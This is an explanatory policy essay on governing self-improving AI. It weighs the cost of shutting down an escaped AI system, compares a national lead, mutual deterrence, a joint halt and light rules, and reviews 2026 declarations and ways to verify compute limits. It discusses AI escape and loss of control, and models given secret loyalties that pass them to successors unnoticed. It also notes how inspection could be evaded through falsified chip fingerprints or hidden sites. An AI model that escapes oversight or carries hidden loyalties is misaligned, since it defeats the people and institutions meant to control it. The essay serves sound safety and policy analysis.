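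In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, and by one estimate cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. A worldwide shutdown to stop an escaped AI system would cost more. If it cost $500 billion and had a one-in-four chance of working, it would be worthwhile only if the system would otherwise do more than $2 trillion of damage. Governments could hardly know this in the first days, when there were few copies of the system and a shutdown was most likely to work.

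The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. Vermeer estimated that covering the United States alone would take dozens of explosions. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation disabled several satellites. A pulse strong enough to destroy data centres could cut off electricity, water and medical care for millions of people, and well-shielded computers might still survive.

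Other nuclear states would also have to believe that the missiles were aimed at an AI. A high-altitude explosion is one way to blind an enemy at the start of a nuclear war, so a country that launched the missiles without those states' agreement could provoke nuclear retaliation.

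## Which arrangement carries the least overall risk?

Every drastic way to stop an escaped AI system could itself do enormous damage, so governments have good reason to decide beforehand who should hold self-improving AI. Advocates have proposed four main arrangements: one country keeps a lead over all others, a few powers deter one another while keeping the technology from everyone else, states jointly limit or halt self-improvement, or states let it spread under light rules.

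### One country keeps a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for an American lead in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

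Aschenbrenner wants the United States to hold the lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point to check its systems, while one two months ahead would have no time to spare. He would also use the lead to make peace. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on who could build it. His precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which most countries agreed not to build weapons and received help with nuclear power.

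Katzke and Futerman object that the assumptions behind this plan also make it dangerous. A lead would be decisive only if capability rose extremely fast, because other states could otherwise build their own systems and keep up. But developers are also most likely to lose control during a very fast rise, and rivals have the most reason to attack then.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and his proposed deal is partly meant to prevent a last-ditch attack. But the offer would come late. Rivals would have the most reason to attack just before an American victory became certain, and after that nothing would force the United States to keep its promise. An earlier offer that provided some of the benefits immediately would be easier to believe.

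Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead, but Chinese laboratories lag by only seven months on average. Even if American research ran at twice its old pace for those seven months, a Chinese laboratory working at the old pace would need only about 14 months to make up the difference. Aschenbrenner also thinks someone could pass on the key methods in a one-hour call. A two-year lead would therefore need far stricter security and probably tighter chip controls, and China might see both as preparations for domination.

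### A few powers deter one another

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that rivals would let one country get so far ahead. They propose that the great powers hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and work together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. The plan doesn't require much trust, since governments that fear each other may still agree that nobody else should have a weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s for this reason.

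*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see what a project is doing and sabotage it. This would be around SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. As AI makes hacking easier, a criminal group may become able to do what only an intelligence service can do now, and no level of security would then keep out criminals while still letting foreign governments in.

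Supporters can reply that the arrangement need not be permanent. Threats of sabotage might slow development long enough for governments to agree on inspections, and Barnett and Scher want more research on how to move from threats to inspections. A temporary arrangement is more plausible than mutual threats that stay stable for decades. But a government that had just found foreign agents in its data centres might be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in.

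### States limit or halt self-improvement together

Supporters of joint limits differ about how much to limit. Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence, but would let them keep competing over technology in general. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to make AI safer, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem determined to run. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a six-month pause in 2023, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

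Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further. They would first build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere) and then use it to halt work on the most advanced AI, possibly for decades. The first step should be easier to agree on than the second, because a government can want the ability to stop without wanting to use it yet.

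Aschenbrenner considers a treaty on AI safety fanciful because a country could break out of it too easily. In the 1980s, the superpowers could reduce their nuclear arsenals fairly safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would gain little. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to rebuild even ten might have dominated the other. He thinks a limit on AI would resemble total disarmament, since a lead of a few months could be decisive.

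This danger is less serious if inspectors can discover a secret project early enough for other states to respond. If the project needs nine months to gain a decisive lead and inspectors need three months to discover it, other states have six months to stop it or restart their own. If the project needs only two months, they find out too late. Breakout also threatens Aschenbrenner's own plan, because a secret Chinese programme could overturn an American lead as well as a treaty.

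Another problem with a long halt is that researchers would keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a dangerous training run fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the permitted limit or restrict research and publication, which American courts might not allow. A three-year halt would therefore be much easier to enforce than a thirty-year one.

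### Capability spreads under light rules

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that global control of AI would be impractical and could itself become a serious danger. He expects that some governments would ignore the rules and that catching them would take intrusive surveillance or even force. He would instead rely on existing laws, professional standards and informal cooperation between countries, and correct problems as they appeared.

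His view has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Light rules would also make it harder for one government or company to monopolise the technology, and people would get its benefits sooner.

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher doubted that governments would stay out of AI for long once it mattered to their armed forces and economies. The American government's pre-release reviews and export order of June 2026 support their view.

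Barnett and Scher also expect developers to publish models that could help terrorists make biological weapons. Some supporters of openness propose "defensive acceleration", which means investing heavily in technologies that protect people. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Thierer's side can point to the repair of the PHP flaws, but programmers can send out a software repair in hours, while a vaccine takes months. Light rules also do nothing to help leading laboratories slow down together.

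### How do the four compare on each risk?

Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios that closely match these arrangements. They use "lock-in" to mean harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country leads | High | Low | High | High |
| Powers deter one another | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
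| States build an off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Light rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and MIRI favours a halt. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they rate an arrangement badly if it lets somebody do so. If a reader thinks they exaggerate this risk and ignores the first column, the halt still does at least as well as the alternatives in the other three.

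A halt compares less favourably once political feasibility is considered. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the four ratings are for a halt that states have managed to implement. A failed attempt might leave careless countries ahead of careful ones.

They are stricter about the American project, which would have to meet seven challenges: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. If it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, its chance of meeting all seven would be only 48%. Some failures would be harmless, however. A project that ran into technical limits might just produce a weaker AI.

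### What if the people in control abuse their power?

Containment can keep an AI system away from foreign spies and terrorists, but it does not restrain the people who control the system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger that such people could use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power normally need many others to help them, or at least not to resist. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A leader with AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would need far fewer people to cooperate.

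Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helps build an AI could make it secretly loyal to himself while it appears to serve the public. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Self-improvement makes secret loyalties especially dangerous. If a model with a secret loyalty helps train its successor, it may pass the loyalty on, and human staff may no longer understand the work well enough to notice. A large lead also makes exclusive access more dangerous, because no outsider has an AI good enough to expose or resist a plot by the people who have that access.

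Aschenbrenner fears this kind of power in the hands of a dictator, who could use robotic police that never refuse an order. Katzke and Futerman think the danger would also exist in a democracy. A project racing to superintelligence would have to work quickly and secretly, so voters and legislators would have little say in it. Trusting an American project more than a Chinese one is reasonable only if courts, Congress and the press can still restrain the people who run it.

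Some safeguards against a coup don't require publishing the weights. Developers could train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and independent auditors could check the models for hidden loyalties. Legislators, courts and several government agencies could use models as capable as the executive's through a supervised service, which would not increase the number of organizations holding the weights. But these safeguards would make theft somewhat easier, because each extra auditor or agency gives spies another person to bribe or another account to steal.

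Nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup, and the argument is mostly theoretical. An international project would probably be harder to take over, because each government would watch the others. It could still become dangerous if those governments agreed to use it against their own citizens, which is one reason to give even a successful halt a medium rating for lock-in.

### A model with invented numbers

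The following calculation uses invented inputs to show how these risks combine. Each input is the chance of a disaster over the same period. Assuming the disasters are independent, the total risk is 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each one. For instance, a single holder with a 3% chance of being attacked and a 1% chance of an accident has a total risk of 1 − (0.97 × 0.99), or 4.0%.

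| Arrangement | Invented inputs | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 3% attack, 1% accident | 4.0% |
| One holder that frightens its rivals more | 15% attack, 1% accident | 15.9% |
| Five holders that race | 2% accident each, 1% war | 10.5% |
| Five holders that threaten sabotage | 0.5% accident each, 3% war | 5.4% |
| A hundred holders under light rules | 0.1% disaster each | 9.5% |
| Joint control that nobody breaks | 1% accident | 1.0% |

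A single holder is safer than five racing holders or a hundred small ones as long as its chance of being attacked stays below about 8.6%. At 15%, a single holder becomes the most dangerous arrangement in the table. The safest arrangement therefore depends on more than the number of holders, because a monopoly can prevent many accidents and still cause a war.

Joint control has the lowest risk in the table only on the assumption that everyone obeys. Suppose cheating would restart the five-way race, which carries a 10.5% risk. If the chance of cheating is *q*, the total risk under joint control is 1.0% × (1 − *q*) + 10.5% × *q*. This exceeds the single holder's 4.0% risk when *q* is above about 31%.

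A fair comparison must also account for the chance that the single holder loses its lead. If there is a 50% chance that theft or independent discovery turns the monopoly into the same five-way race, its risk rises from 4.0% to about 7.2%. Joint control is then safer unless the chance of cheating is above about 66%. Supporters of an American lead often ask how a treaty could survive cheating, but they should take the risk of spying just as seriously.

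The ranking also depends on the risk of abuse of power. A single holder becomes as risky as a hundred holders if there is a 5.8% chance that the people in control use the system to seize power. This assumes that a hundred holders would prevent one another from seizing power, which is optimistic if a few of them are much stronger than the rest.

The table also gives every disaster equal weight. If losing control of an AI were ten times as bad as a war, the expected harm from five racing holders would equal about 0.97 wars, compared with 0.25 for one holder with a 15% chance of being attacked. That monopoly would then be better than the race after all. Someone who thinks humanity could recover from a war but not from a loss of control has good reason to accept more rivalry in return for fewer accidents.

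### Which of these numbers could evidence narrow?

Evidence could improve estimates of accident risk, but years without a disaster would improve them only slowly. If five developers each worked for four years without one, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that each developer's yearly risk was below about 14%. Showing that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of disaster-free work, added up across developers. Near-misses are much more common, so researchers could learn more, and sooner, from reports of escapes and failed shutdowns.

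The chance of a preventive attack is harder to estimate. No past case closely resembles an attack on an American or Chinese AI project. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. War games and intelligence about what leaders believe might show which events would alarm them most, but this evidence is unlikely to distinguish a 3% chance of attack from a 15% one. In the table, that difference moves the single-holder arrangement from second-safest to most dangerous.

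Governments could test how well inspectors detect cheating by asking one team to hide a forbidden training run and another to find it, then counting how often the second team fails. The test would not measure how often countries would try to cheat, although they should try less often if they expect to get caught.

Experts hired to attack a laboratory's defences can test the risk of theft in a similar way. The risk of abuse of power is harder to test, since someone who passes an audit may be innocent or may be good at hiding. For both war and abuse, governments may do better to reduce the risk than to spend years trying to measure it.

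### What have states signed?

States have taken first steps towards cooperation. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September with the names of leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, and of the president of the European Commission. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

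Their third request is the most relevant to self-improving AI. They ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. They don't say what the thresholds should be or what states should do after AI crosses one.

The United States and China are missing, along with Britain, France, Japan, India and Russia. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence in its headline. France then hosted its own initiative. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

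The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The companies on the Dutch list include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch and French texts include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text omits it.

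Developers who signed promised to build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That matters for self-improving AI, which may do its most important work before release. But the promise covers only one part of containment, because a developer does not control stolen or published weights. The signatories also promised to evaluate models with common methods, and recognised the value of sharing warnings about incidents where a developer loses control of an AI.

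*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and neither it nor the September call is legally binding or carries penalties.

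The signatories still have some influence. The Netherlands, which joined both initiatives, is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, and Japan makes other essential equipment and materials for chip factories. If these countries wanted to enforce a limit on AI, they could supply only those who cooperate. Neither document commits them to do so, and the United States would probably resist pressure on its own companies.

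China and the United States reached an understanding in November that humans should be involved in major military operations, but it covers the use of AI in war, not its development. Bessent described the understanding in a CNBC interview, which AsiaOne reported. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

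*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that no joint text is publicly known and that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could break the new promise without the other noticing, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or only approved what a machine recommended.

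A race could make this promise harder to keep. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear forces, and mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. That system could help launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed Soviet leaders. A country that feared an AI-assisted first strike might want something similar.

The two presidents are further apart on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead and that competition between the two countries would not affect the military understanding. So the American government is trying to combine the first arrangement with a little of the third. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in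 mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How could inspectors check a limit on self-improvement?

Inspectors can check how many chips a data centre has, how much electricity it uses and, with access, what the chips are doing. Governments could begin with sales records and satellite images. A site with 100,000 leading chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to conceal, but one with 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

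In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect known sites. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would log its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on randomly chosen chips matched the log. If 1% of the chips at a site had taken part in a secret run, checking 300 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The method fails if the developer can falsify the fingerprints or train the model at a site inspectors don't know about.

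Self-improvement is harder to detect than a large training run. A laboratory could have thousands of copies of an existing model write code and plan experiments, and the activity on its chips would look much like answering customers' questions. A treaty might therefore need to limit the share of computing power that a company can use for AI research, and let inspectors examine samples of the work. If companies worried about their trade secrets, inspectors could instead restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but the groups could not easily train a large model together. This would slow the development of successor models, though AI agents could still run small experiments.

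A complete halt at a site would be simpler to confirm, because inspectors could seal the chips and watch the electricity meter without learning anything about the model. But a company that sells AI services would lose its income while the chips were off, so governments are more likely to accept a halt in an emergency than as a permanent rule.

Katzke and Futerman note that verification has worked best when the banned activity was easy to distinguish from civilian work and separate from the wider economy. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI research inside a commercial laboratory is closer to the biological weapons case, so inspectors would need much more access than they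 did for missiles.

Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor agreements, and Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest AI inspectors. Both countries would have to trust that nobody had given such an inspector a secret loyalty, so they might need to build and test it together.

Friendly countries could try these methods before asking rivals to accept them. In 2009, Britain and Norway rehearsed a nuclear disarmament inspection. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear state, and British inspectors checked the dismantling of a mock warhead without learning its secrets. Both countries signed the Paris Call, and they could hold a similar exercise in a data centre, with a forbidden training run hidden among legal ones.
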